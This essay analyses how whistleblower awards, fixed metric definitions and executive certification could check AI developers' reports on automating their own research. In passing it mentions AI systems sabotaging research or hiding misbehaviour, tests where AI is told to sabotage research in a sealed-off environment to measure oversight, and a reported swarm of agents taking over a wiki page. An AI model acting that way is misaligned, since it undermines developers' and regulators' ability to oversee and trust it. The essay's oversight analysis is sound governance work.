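# Whistleblower rewards as a check on AI developers' reports about automated research

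## What AI developers report about automated research, and why outsiders cannot check it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI development, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers that train the most capable AI models, published figures on how much of their own research is now automated in this way. An automation report is any statement of this kind, whether voluntary or required by law. Governments have reason to want such reports because, if AI speeds up AI development, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them, and fewer people would be watching the research as it happens. But nearly every number in an automation report comes from the developer's own records, and outsiders have little to check it against. One possible remedy is to pay people who expose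 false statements by their employers, as the US government does in securities and fraud enforcement.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) on its website on 6 September. The most widely repeated figure from the paper is that, by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. An agent here is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, writing code, running it and reacting to the result. Before June, the agents' combined running time was less than the humans' combined hours. Use was very uneven, with the median researcher using more than $600 of agent work a day and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

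To calculate the ratio, OpenAI adds up the hours that agents ran, converts them into eight-hour days and compares the total with human workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, spread over many agents running at once, including "subagents" that other agents launched. An agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds six hours to the total. The dollar figures also measure the volume of use and give little indication of what OpenAI got for it, because OpenAI values the usage at API prices, which is what an outside customer would pay.

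To measure results more directly, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at its researchers' requests and to sort the tasks by how long a human would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI excluded cases where the classifier could not determine the outcome, as well as data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. These exclusions are sensible, but an outsider would need the session logs to find out how much they changed the result.

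OpenAI also reports more modest evidence. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although its computing power also grew a good deal over that period. Traffic fell in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. High-level planning remained a very small share of agents' output.

The company is fairly frank about the limits of its measurements, which it calls preliminary. It expects the overall pace of research to lag behind these metrics, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and become the bottleneck. Its agent-use figures cover most but not all usage, and it counts anyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

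The breadth of that definition affects the ratio. In a hypothetical organisation with 1,000 staff, agents put in 3,100 workdays each day, a ratio of 3.1. If 300 of the staff are managers and support people who hardly use agents, counting only the other 700 raises the ratio to about 4.4. The organisation could honestly report either figure, and a reader who sees only the ratio cannot tell which definition it used.

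The number also changed meaning in press coverage. In Fortune, Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that agents now produce more than three days of "research output" for every day that humans work, which is a much stronger claim than one about running time. He also wrote that several teams had given up their office hours for troubleshooting, where OpenAI had mentioned one. Later that month, OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay about what businesses can gain from more capable models, cited the 3.1 figure as an example from the company's own team. Nothing suggests the figure is wrong, but it has sales value, which matters when outsiders cannot check it.

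Anthropic's figures, published by 17 September, make comparison harder still. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Its headline finding, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, is that Anthropic's model leads about a quarter of the work. OpenAI's ratio, converted to a share, would give agents about 76 percent of all workdays. The two shares can't be compared directly, because OpenAI counted hours and Anthropic judged who was leading. Anthropic plans to bring in third-party evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would help check Anthropic's numbers, but on terms that Anthropic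 has agreed to.

### What a fuller report would contain

Researchers had worked out a more systematic list six months earlier. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics in four categories:

- Experimental metrics come from tests on AI systems. In one of them, a developer instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed-off environment and records what percentage of the attempts its oversight catches.
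- Survey-based metrics come from asking staff, for example how many hours a week AI tools save them on a given kind of task.
- Operational metrics track research as it goes on. Software could log how researchers divide their time, and a shift from writing code to reviewing code that AI wrote would be strong evidence of automation.
- Organisational metrics describe the company's structure and spending. The simplest is the capital share: the cost of computing for research, divided by all research spending including salaries, times 100.

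Chan and colleagues say that none of these measures is enough alone. The capital share should rise as AI takes over work from people, but it also rises when chips get more expensive or a company starts a bigger training run. Staff may misjudge how much time AI saves them. Using several measures together is meant to compensate for the flaws in each.

The authors rate how sensitive each of the 14 metrics is. Benchmark scores and staff surveys rate low, so companies may well publish them without being asked. How a company divides its computing power rates high, and so does the part AI plays in major decisions such as launching a training run or releasing a model. A voluntary system will therefore tend to produce the metrics that matter less to competitors, and quite possibly less to regulators. Whether a metric is informative is a separate question from whether an employee could prove a company's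 report of it false.

### Who wants the reports required

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law dated 2 June 2026, proposes requiring companies to track and report their progress toward recursive self-improvement, meaning AI development that AI itself speeds up. Developers would share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, and outside assessors certified by the center would periodically evaluate them. Public versions of the reports could leave out trade secrets and security details. The center could make recommendations but could not block a release.

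*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a stricter design. It borrows from the rules for publicly traded companies, which file a quarterly report called a 10-Q and a prompt notice called an 8-K when something important happens. A developer would file figures on its research automation every quarter and report any material change within four business days of discovering it. The duty would fall on the handful of companies that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

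The group suggests that filings give priority to measures an examiner could trace in records, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work or the share of AI output that a human looked at. A developer's own estimates, such as how many researchers its agents are equivalent to, would only supplement these measures. The filings would be confidential, with public summaries limited to safety, evaluation and oversight. Companies would be penalized for knowingly false statements, but not for honest mistakes they correct or for truthful reports that alarm people.

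Pressure for disclosure grew during the autumn. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into whether companies keep their own safety commitments. A week later, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* on a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. In January, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) had found that the new transparency rules, including California's SB 53, did little to reveal indicators of automation, and that outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release.

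### The regulator's problem

Requiring AI developers to report how automated their research is does not ensure that the figures they report are true. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) has to rely on another (the agent) who knows more and wants something else. The term has nothing to do with AI agents. Shareholders have this problem with managers, and insurers have it with drivers. Here the principal is the regulator and the agent is the developer. The regulator does not know how automated the research is, and it does not see how the developer arrived at its figure, such as which staff it counted or which sessions it excluded.

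An employer in this position can write a contract that rewards the results it wants. A regulator has not hired the developer, and mostly has to work with penalties. Whether those are enough depends on a simple sum. Let *G* be what a developer gains from a false report, *S* the sanction (the fine or other payment if the falsehood comes out) and *p* the detection probability, meaning the chance that someone exposes the false report and the sanction follows. A developer that cared only about money would report truthfully when

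*p* × *S* > *G*

If a false report is worth $50 million to a developer and the sanction is $100 million, the detection probability has to be above one half to deter it. If the probability is 4 percent, the sanction has to exceed $1.25 billion. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores reputation and the honesty of many of the people who compile such figures. Still, it shows that a regulator can either raise the sanction, which has political and legal limits, or find a way to raise the detection probability.

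Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate their figures, so a regulator cannot correct for any bias by roughly adjusting every figure in the same direction.

Chan and colleagues worry that companies could play down how much of their research is automated for fear of government intervention. Developers' own safety policies give them another reason to understate it. OpenAI has set a "High" threshold at models that help as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic has set one at compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Toner and colleagues point out that several companies treat such capabilities as triggers for tighter safety and security measures. These measures require money and time, so a developer close to a threshold saves both by reporting that it is still below it. Even the promise not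 to punish truthful disclosure would remove only part of the temptation, because under the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, findings from the filings can lead to heavier reporting duties and inform the next round of standards.

Developers also have reasons to overstate their progress to investors, customers and possible recruits. Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investment. Chan and colleagues expect developers to publish strong results for marketing and recruiting, and to leave weak ones unpublished. OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern" shows how much room developers have to overstate. The company set that goal in the autumn of 2025 with a deadline of September 2026, and in September 2026 it announced that it had met the goal by its own measurements. The claim may well be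 right, but OpenAI both set the target and judged whether it had met it.

A developer may have reasons to distort the same metric in either direction. One of the 14 metrics compares AI systems working alone with mixed teams of people and AI. If the mixed teams do much better, Chan and colleagues observe, the result could undercut marketing claims about agents. If the AI systems do better alone, it could raise fears about jobs or uncontrolled AI progress. An outsider who suspects distortion may therefore not know whether the reported figure is too high or too low. A developer could also give investors an impressive figure and report a modest one in a confidential filing. The regulator could compare the two, but investors could not.

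Developers can also leave things out of their reports. Kahn reported that evidence had emerged, days before OpenAI's report, of a swarm of the company's agents taking over a German wiki page, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. Outsiders could find traces of that incident on the public internet, but the traces of a choice about how to count agent-hours are on the company's servers, which outsiders cannot inspect.

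### Paying the people who know

The usual proposal for checking developers' reports is an audit, in which a regulator or an independent body examines the developer's records and systems. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that third-party auditors verify regular reports of how developers use their computing power. Such audits need expert staff and deep access to some of the most closely guarded systems in the industry, and Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that no healthy market of independent verifiers exists yet. These obstacles have led to interest in whistleblowers, who already have access.

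An insider is a current or former employee or contractor who knows facts about the developer that outsiders do not. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. A tip is a whistleblower's report to an authority. Whistleblowers risk retaliation, which is any harm done to them for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion, lost equity or blacklisting.

A whistleblower award is money that the government pays to someone whose tip leads to a penalty, usually as a share of that penalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, runs a large programme of this kind. Such a programme could not reward tips about false reports on automated research unless a law penalised those reports.

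A qui tam suit gives a private person a larger role than supplying information. That person, called the relator, sues on the government's behalf and receives a share of whatever the case recovers. The name is short for a Latin phrase describing someone who sues for the king as well as for himself. In the United States, the main law allowing such suits is the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government. If the government declines to take over a case under that act, the relator can usually pursue it alone.

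The proposal would put whistleblower rewards to a new use, checking developers' reports about automated research. The regulator lacks the facts to check these reports, but staff learn them through their work. Whoever built OpenAI's classifier knows which sessions it discarded. An engineer knows whether human review of AI-written code involves reading it or just clicking "approve"; Chan and colleagues warn that official lists of what AI systems may do can differ from practice for this reason. The proposal would offer such people money to contradict a false report and announce the offer in advance. A developer tempted to distort its figures would then have to consider everyone who could tell and what each of them stood to gain.

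Outsiders already rely on insiders to a small extent. Toner and colleagues used private conversations, including with participants at a closed workshop, to judge whether companies' accounts of heavy AI use by their own technical staff were marketing, and concluded that the use was real. That worked because the answer suited the companies, but someone asked to report that an employer's official filing is false would be acting against the employer's interests.

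Suppose 30 people know that a figure is false and each has a 3 percent chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is about 60 percent. That would exceed the one-half threshold in the earlier example if every tip led to a sanction, but not every tip will. Assuming independence is also generous, because colleagues share loyalties and fears. Still, rewards are appealing because a modest increase in each person's willingness to report adds up when many people know.

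Quite a few insiders seem to care about the subject. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. But signing a public appeal with many others is very different from giving a regulator evidence against one's own employer, so the number should not be read as a count of likely whistleblowers. The blueprints from OpenAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation would protect people who do report, but neither proposes to pay them.

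If automation lets developers do the same research with fewer people, fewer people will know how the figures came about. If five people know instead of 30, and each still has a 3 percent chance of reporting within the year, the chance of at least one tip drops to about 14 percent.

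## Choosing claims that staff could show to be false

A whistleblower can earn an award only if the regulator imposes a sanction, which requires proof that the developer stated something untrue. A server log can settle whether "Our agents ran for 40,000 hours in August" is true. Nobody could earn an award by contradicting "AI is transforming the way we do research", because the claim is too vague to be proved false. Much of what developers publish about AI research automation falls between these two examples in precision. The people who write the reporting rules can require more specific claims, which gives them a good deal of control over what an award programme can police.

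### A test for each reported item

Four questions help to sort the items a regulator might require:

1. Do the rules define the quantity so closely that two honest people with the same records would reach the same answer?
2. Does the developer keep a record of it?
3. Which employees see that record?
4. Could one of them show that the report and the record disagree?

The fourth question is stricter than it looks because many metrics are ratios, and different departments often hold the records for the numerator and the denominator. An employee who sees only one of them may suspect that a figure is false but be unable to show it.

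The table applies these questions to seven of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. The last two columns are inferences from how large technology companies usually work, and a particular developer may differ.

| Metric | Definition | Record | Who sees it | Could one employee prove a false report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute distribution (how computing power divides among training, experiments, internal agents and customers) | Needs standard categories | Cluster schedules, cost accounts | Infrastructure, planning and finance staff | Yes for large shifts; hard where the dispute is about categories |
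| Headcount of AI researchers | Needs a rule on who counts | Payroll and personnel files | Personnel and finance staff, managers | Yes |
| Capital share (computing as a share of research spending) | Fairly clear; tax law already defines research spending | Company ledgers | A few finance staff | Yes, but few people see both halves |
| Researcher time allocation | Blurred, since one hour can fit several activities | None, unless the developer installs tracking software | The team that runs the software | Yes for that team; other staff know only their own hours |
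| AI permission lists (what AI systems may do without human approval) | Clear once the rules name the actions | Written policies, access settings, code history | Many engineers | Yes; one forbidden action in the logs may be enough |
| Subversion incidents (AI systems sabotaging research or hiding misbehaviour) | Poor; sabotage can look like a misunderstood instruction | Incident reports, monitoring alerts | Security and safety staff, the affected team | Yes for a recorded incident left out of the report; no for one that nobody detected |
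| Staff-survey estimates of speedup | Depends on the wording of the question | Survey responses | Whoever ran the survey | Yes for a misquoted survey; no for the speedup itself |

Compute distribution is a good choice because the records that staff would need already exist for other reasons. Chan and colleagues expect developers to track their computing power meticulously, since a large training run takes months of planning and needs reserved hardware. A developer that misreported it would contradict documents that its engineers and accountants use in their work. Misreporting would be harder to show where the categories overlap. When an agent launches an experiment that trains a small model, the computing could count as training, experimentation or internal agent use.

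Permission lists make claims that staff can show to be false. If a developer reports that its AI systems cannot change production code without human approval, a single unapproved change disproves the claim, and many engineers can search the code's history for one. Perfunctory approval is harder to catch, because an engineer who approves a 3,000-line change after 20 seconds still satisfies a rule that requires only human sign-off.

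*Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, reports a related measure from Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. Cotra would like to know what fraction of pull requests are both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. A pull request is a proposal to merge new code into an existing project, and the software that handles it normally records who submitted it and who approved it. If a numerical threshold replaced "mostly" and there were a reliable way to label AI-written code, the measure would pass all four questions, and hundreds of people could check it.

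Some of the most informative metrics do not produce claims that staff could show to be false. Chan and colleagues suggest four metrics for confidential reporting to governments: compute distribution, capital share, subversion incidents and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. To measure the last of these, a developer would ask staff to rate how crucial an AI system had been to each decision. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers might understate AI's part to protect their own reputations. If the report gives a rating of 2 and a colleague would have given 5, the colleague holds a different opinion, and no document could show which rating is right. A regulator may still want this metric, but will have to check it by some means other than whistleblower awards.

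### Why a claimed speedup is the hardest to disprove

Governments would most like to know how much AI speeds up a developer's research overall. A claim about this compares what happened with what would have happened without AI, which no log records. It also depends on the baseline period, what counts as progress, and how much of the change is credited to AI.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same document, which METR read, the company was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but it also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. An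 employee with both versions could have shown that the public statement was more confident than the company's own analysis supported, but that would not have made the statement false.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining the question at Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR could not settle the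 number even with that much access, so an individual employee would struggle to show that the company's figure is wrong.

There is also the matter of what to credit to AI. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50 percent, on the grounds that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

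*L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *C*⁰·⁴⁵

where *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *C* is computing power for research. Suppose, with invented inputs, that AI quadruples the effective labour. Progress speeds up about 2.1 times. If the company also quadruples its computing power, because it now has so many more ideas to test, progress speeds up 4 times. The company could report that AI had sped up its research by 2.1 times, or by 4, and defend either figure.

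These ambiguities matter because Anthropic's safety threshold depends on a doubling of the pace of progress. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must also be a plausible cause of the doubling. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment, read the public version and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. None of these positions is a lie, and a tip from someone who preferred one of them would not make another a lie.

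### How well staff can judge their own speedup

A randomised trial suggests that the people doing the research cannot simply tell how AI affects the speed of their work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They usually recorded their screens, and they noted how long each task took.

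The programmers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists estimating 39 percent and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

This was a small study of people working on large codebases they knew very well, with AI tools from the first half of 2025. Becker and colleagues cautioned that the slowdown might not hold in other settings or for later models, and today's models are far more capable. They calculated the slowdown from times the programmers recorded themselves. This matters for whistleblowers because the same people who kept usable records of each task were wrong about both the direction and the size of the overall effect.

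Even records of working time have since become less dependable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025. The data METR (2026) released cover 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers who had also taken part in the first study were now about 18 percent faster with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower). New recruits were about 4 percent faster (from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower).

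METR considers both estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and lower pay probably deterred others. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. People who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. Running many agents at once is now common inside AI developers, so the same problem would affect any figure based on hours that staff record themselves.

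Surveys give larger numbers. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 about AI's effect on their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the value of their work rose only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can rise more than value when, for example, a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard that would once have taken days and that the project barely needs. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public output from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. In a separate review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size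 and framing.

An insider's sincere impression of a speedup is therefore weak evidence, whether it is higher or lower than the official figure. An engineer may believe that research is going three times as fast as the company admits, but that belief depends on a guess about how fast it would go without AI. The engineer's account of a number on an internal dashboard, or of an instruction to leave something out, is much stronger evidence because it describes something the engineer saw.

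### What kinds of misreporting a tip can expose

A developer can mislead a regulator in at least four ways, and awards do not work equally well against them.

The clearest kind of false claim is a number that, under the report's own definition, doesn't match the developer's records. A whistleblower can fully expose it if they can identify the relevant record.

A developer can report a figure that is accurate but misleading by choosing a convenient definition. Becker and colleagues give examples from software, where researchers often measure productivity by counting lines of code or completed tasks. AI can write wordier code that does the same thing, and programmers can split one task into several, so both counts can rise when no more work gets done. If the developer can choose its own definition, a tip can reveal at most how it chose, for instance that managers saw one version of a metric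 every week and the regulator got another. If the rules fix the definition, a developer that quietly uses a different one is reporting a false number.

A developer's report might omit an event, such as an incident in which an AI system tampered with an experiment. A tip can expose the omission if somebody wrote the incident down and the developer had a duty to report it. Without that duty, the developer can't be sanctioned for leaving it out. One incident report can be enough evidence, so a single employee can often prove an omission more easily than a wrong ratio.

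Claims about quantities that nobody measured are the hardest to show false. For example, Chan and colleagues list the proportion of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects as a metric, but measuring it would require a system for tracking that work and its later faults. A developer that never builds the system can truthfully answer that it has no figure. Its staff may be sure that defects are accumulating, but they have no record that contradicts the report. Awards could make this worse, since a developer that worries its logs will be used as evidence against it has a reason to keep fewer of them.

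### A report of 2 and a log of 4

An invented example shows what a good tip would need. A developer has 1,000 research staff, who together work 8,000 hours a day. It reports 2 agent-workdays for every human workday, which implies 16,000 agent-hours a day. OpenAI has published this kind of ratio. But the logs from the system that runs the agents total 32,000 agent-hours a day, a ratio of 4. The developer has a motive to underreport because its safety policy requires costly new precautions once the ratio passes 3.

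The higher figure would leave traces in several places. Infrastructure engineers can query the logs. Finance staff see the internal bill for agent use, which would be about twice what the report implies. An analyst wrote the script that calculates the ratio from the logs, and its edit history shows who changed it and when. Managers may have seen the number rise on a dashboard. Policy staff and lawyers exchanged drafts of the report, perhaps with comments on whether the figure would alarm anyone.

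Few of these people could prove the discrepancy alone. If the report is confidential, the engineer who sees 4 on a dashboard may never learn that the developer reported 2 to the regulator. The policy writer knows the report says 2 but took that figure from a spreadsheet. The analyst probably knows both figures, and may be the only person below the executives who does.

Even the analyst's evidence might have an innocent explanation:

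- The report might count only the agents that staff launched directly, while the logs also include the subagents that those agents launched.
- The reporting rules might count another 1,000 people in infrastructure and support as research staff, which would halve the ratio.
- The report might give an average for the quarter, and the log might cover its last week. OpenAI's ratio rose from below 1 before June to 3.1 by mid-August, so at that pace an average and a closing figure can easily differ by a factor of two.
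- Agents might spend half their logged time waiting for experiments to finish, and the developer might have decided to exclude it.

A whistleblower who brings only the log has found a discrepancy but has not yet shown that the report is false. To show that, they also need the definition the developer was supposed to use and the script it did use. The innocent explanation becomes much harder to believe if the developer counted subagents in its last three reports and removed them in the week the ratio came out at 4. A message asking the analyst to "get this under 3" would almost rule it out.

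### Drafting rules that make a false report provable

Most of those innocent explanations exist because nobody has defined the ratio. A regulator could define it in a page or two, by specifying whether subagents and waiting time count, which staff to include and which dates to cover. A draft of the categories of research work already exists. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks under six headings, such as designing experiments and running them. OpenAI used this taxonomy in September to classify what its agents were doing. Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 for no automation to 5 for full autonomy, but it describes those ratings as quite subjective, so the task list would make a better legal standard than the scores.

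Fixed definitions go out of date, particularly in a field where working methods change within months. The rules could let developers change a definition if they report figures under both the old and new definitions for a couple of quarters. The regulator could then see for itself when a sudden drop was caused by a new way of counting.

Since a claim about the overall speedup can't be proved, the rules can ask for a related claim that can be. A developer could report the exact survey question, how many staff received it and how the answers were distributed. This would not show whether the staff were right, but anyone who had handled the responses could expose a misquoted result. A developer could also report experiments. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models and had eight hours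 to make a model-training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. The pilot covers one task and compares two models with each other, so it cannot show how much faster AI makes research as a whole. But its result comes from recorded times and scores, which would contradict a false account of it.

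Record-keeping duties address the case where a developer would rather not know the true figures. The rules would list what a developer must measure, and require it to keep the daily totals, the scripts that produced each reported figure and the drafts of the report for several years. A missing record would itself be a violation, so staff could prove a violation even when the underlying number no longer exists. Totals and scripts are cheap to store, but a regulator that wants staff to cooperate might leave out detailed tracking of how researchers spend their days, because staff will object to the surveillance. The developer should also have to show the final figures to the employees who supplied the data, because they are best able to contradict a confidential report and would not otherwise see it.

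The last fix is to make named executives sign the reports. The model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no omission that makes it misleading. They also take responsibility for the internal controls meant to bring such facts to their attention. Section 906 requires a second certification for reports containing financial statements. An officer who knowingly certifies a non-compliant report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the act is wilful.

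The chief executive and the head of research might sign an automation report. The threat of prison would presumably make them careful, but the effect further down the company may matter more to an award programme. Executives who have to sign for facts they have not checked tend to ask their subordinates to sign for the parts they know. In the invented example, the analyst and the manager who asked for the change would both have to confirm the ratio in writing. A refusal or a written objection would leave dated evidence.

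Certification has weaknesses. An executive who avoids learning about a problem can still truthfully sign a statement made "to my knowledge", although the duty to maintain controls makes this harder. An executive can also honestly certify a claim that rests on a convenient definition. Lawyers who review a certified document will cut anything the rules do not require, so the public could lose some of the kind of candid discussion of limits that OpenAI included in its September report. A regulator could reduce that loss by requiring signatures only for items that pass the four questions. The developer's best guess at its overall speedup, and the methods behind it, would go in an uncertified section, where an honest mistake would carry no penalty.

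## Setting the size of the award

An award programme works only if an insider who knows that a report is false finds it worthwhile to come forward, and a developer tempted to file a false report expects to lose by doing so. A short inequality describes each condition, and both depend heavily on the size of the sanction.

### The insider's decision

Suppose an insider can prove that an automation report is false. Let *F* be the sanction, *a* the share of it that the insider receives as an award, and *p* the chance that a tip leads to a sanction. Reporting may also have a value apart from money, such as a clear conscience, and it has a personal cost, such as a lost job. Call these *m* and *c*, both in dollars. The insider reports if

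*p* × *a* × *F* + *m* > *c*

The main US programmes pay 15 to 30 percent of the recovery in a successful qui tam suit and 10 to 30 percent of the sanction resulting from a tip to the SEC (Bigus and Momsen 2023, *Whistleblowing*). Bigus and Momsen add that an earlier US programme, for reports of insider trading, was more or less ineffective because it paid too little.

Take a sanction of $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows for a violation. With an award of 30 percent and an even chance of success, the insider can expect $150,000 on average. An engineer at a leading developer might have $2 million of equity at risk. If money were the only motive and reporting meant losing all the equity, the sanction would have to be at least

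*F* = *c* / (*p* × *a*) = $2 million / (0.5 × 0.3) ≈ $13.3 million

With a sanction of $1 million, the engineer's conscience would have to be worth $1.85 million to close the gap.

Even a $13.3 million sanction is too low for most people, because the engineer is certain to lose the equity but has only a 50% chance of receiving the award. Suppose the engineer's entire wealth is $3 million, including the equity, and that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them, a common assumption in economics. If the tip fails, they are left with $1 million. For reporting to be worth the risk, they need to end up with $9 million if it succeeds, since tripling their wealth balances an equal chance of losing two-thirds of it. That requires an award of $8 million, and therefore a sanction of about $26.7 million.

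The required sanction is just as sensitive to the other terms. Legal protection that cut the chance of losing the equity to one in four would reduce *c* to $500,000, and a sanction of $3.3 million would then be enough for a risk-neutral engineer to report. If vague reporting rules halved the chance that a tip succeeds, the sanction would have to double.

### The developer's decision

The developer's condition is the same as before, with *G* as the gain from a false report. Only the letters for the sanction, *F*, and the detection probability, *Q*, are new, since *p* now stands for the chance that a tip succeeds:

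*Q* × *F* ≥ *G*

If a falsehood can come out only through tips, *Q* is at most *p*, and it is lower if all the witnesses might stay silent. The number of witnesses therefore matters a great deal. In the simplest case, there is a single engineer who is sure to report, and *Q* equals *p*.

A sanction of $13.3 million is enough to bring the engineer forward, but it would not stop the developer in the earlier example from lying. That developer gains $50 million from a false report, so it would profit even if it were certain to pay the sanction.

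Legislators could make sanctions much larger by tying them to revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing cited in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). At that rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, and a sanction of 1 percent would be $680 million. The table compares four sanctions, assuming a 30 percent award and an even chance that a tip succeeds.

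| Sanction | Award if the tip succeeds | Expected award | Detection probability that deters a $50 million lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $300,000 | $150,000 | None is high enough |
| $13.3 million | $4 million | $2 million | None is high enough |
| $100 million | $30 million | $15 million | 50 percent |
| $680 million | $204 million | $102 million | 7.4 percent |

With the revenue-based sanction, the expected award is 51 times the engineer's equity. A tip with a 1 percent chance of success would be worth sending.

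The law would have to define annual revenue carefully for companies that grow this fast. The growth rates in Anthropic's filing imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Its revenue over the last four quarters was therefore probably between $35 billion and $38 billion. A sanction based on that total would be little more than half as large as one based on the current rate.

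One percent may still be too little, since it amounts to less than four days' revenue. If a false report let a developer avoid safety precautions that would have delayed an important model by a month, the developer could gain well over $680 million, and even certain detection would not deter it. The $50 million figure is only an illustration, so a legislator would want an estimate of the real cost of delay before choosing a percentage.

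### How the award should vary from case to case

The two conditions give a minimum award, but a government also has to consider the awards' downsides for society. Yehonatan Givati, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University, modelled that problem in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016; introduction reproduced on the law blog barnoldlaw, 2015). In the model, an employer decides whether to break the law, and an employee decides whether to report the violation. An employee who reports suffers some personal harm. The employee can also make a false report, which has some chance of succeeding.

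The best award at first rises with what an employee stands to lose by reporting, because it takes more money to bring the employee forward and keep the employer honest. When the loss would be very large, the best award drops to zero, because society is better off tolerating the violation than inducing people to ruin themselves by reporting it.

The best award also rises and then drops to zero as false reports become more likely to succeed. An employer who may be punished anyway has less to gain from obeying the law. If *Q*₀ is the chance that a false tip gets an honest developer sanctioned, the developer's condition becomes

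(*Q* − *Q*₀) × *F* ≥ *G*

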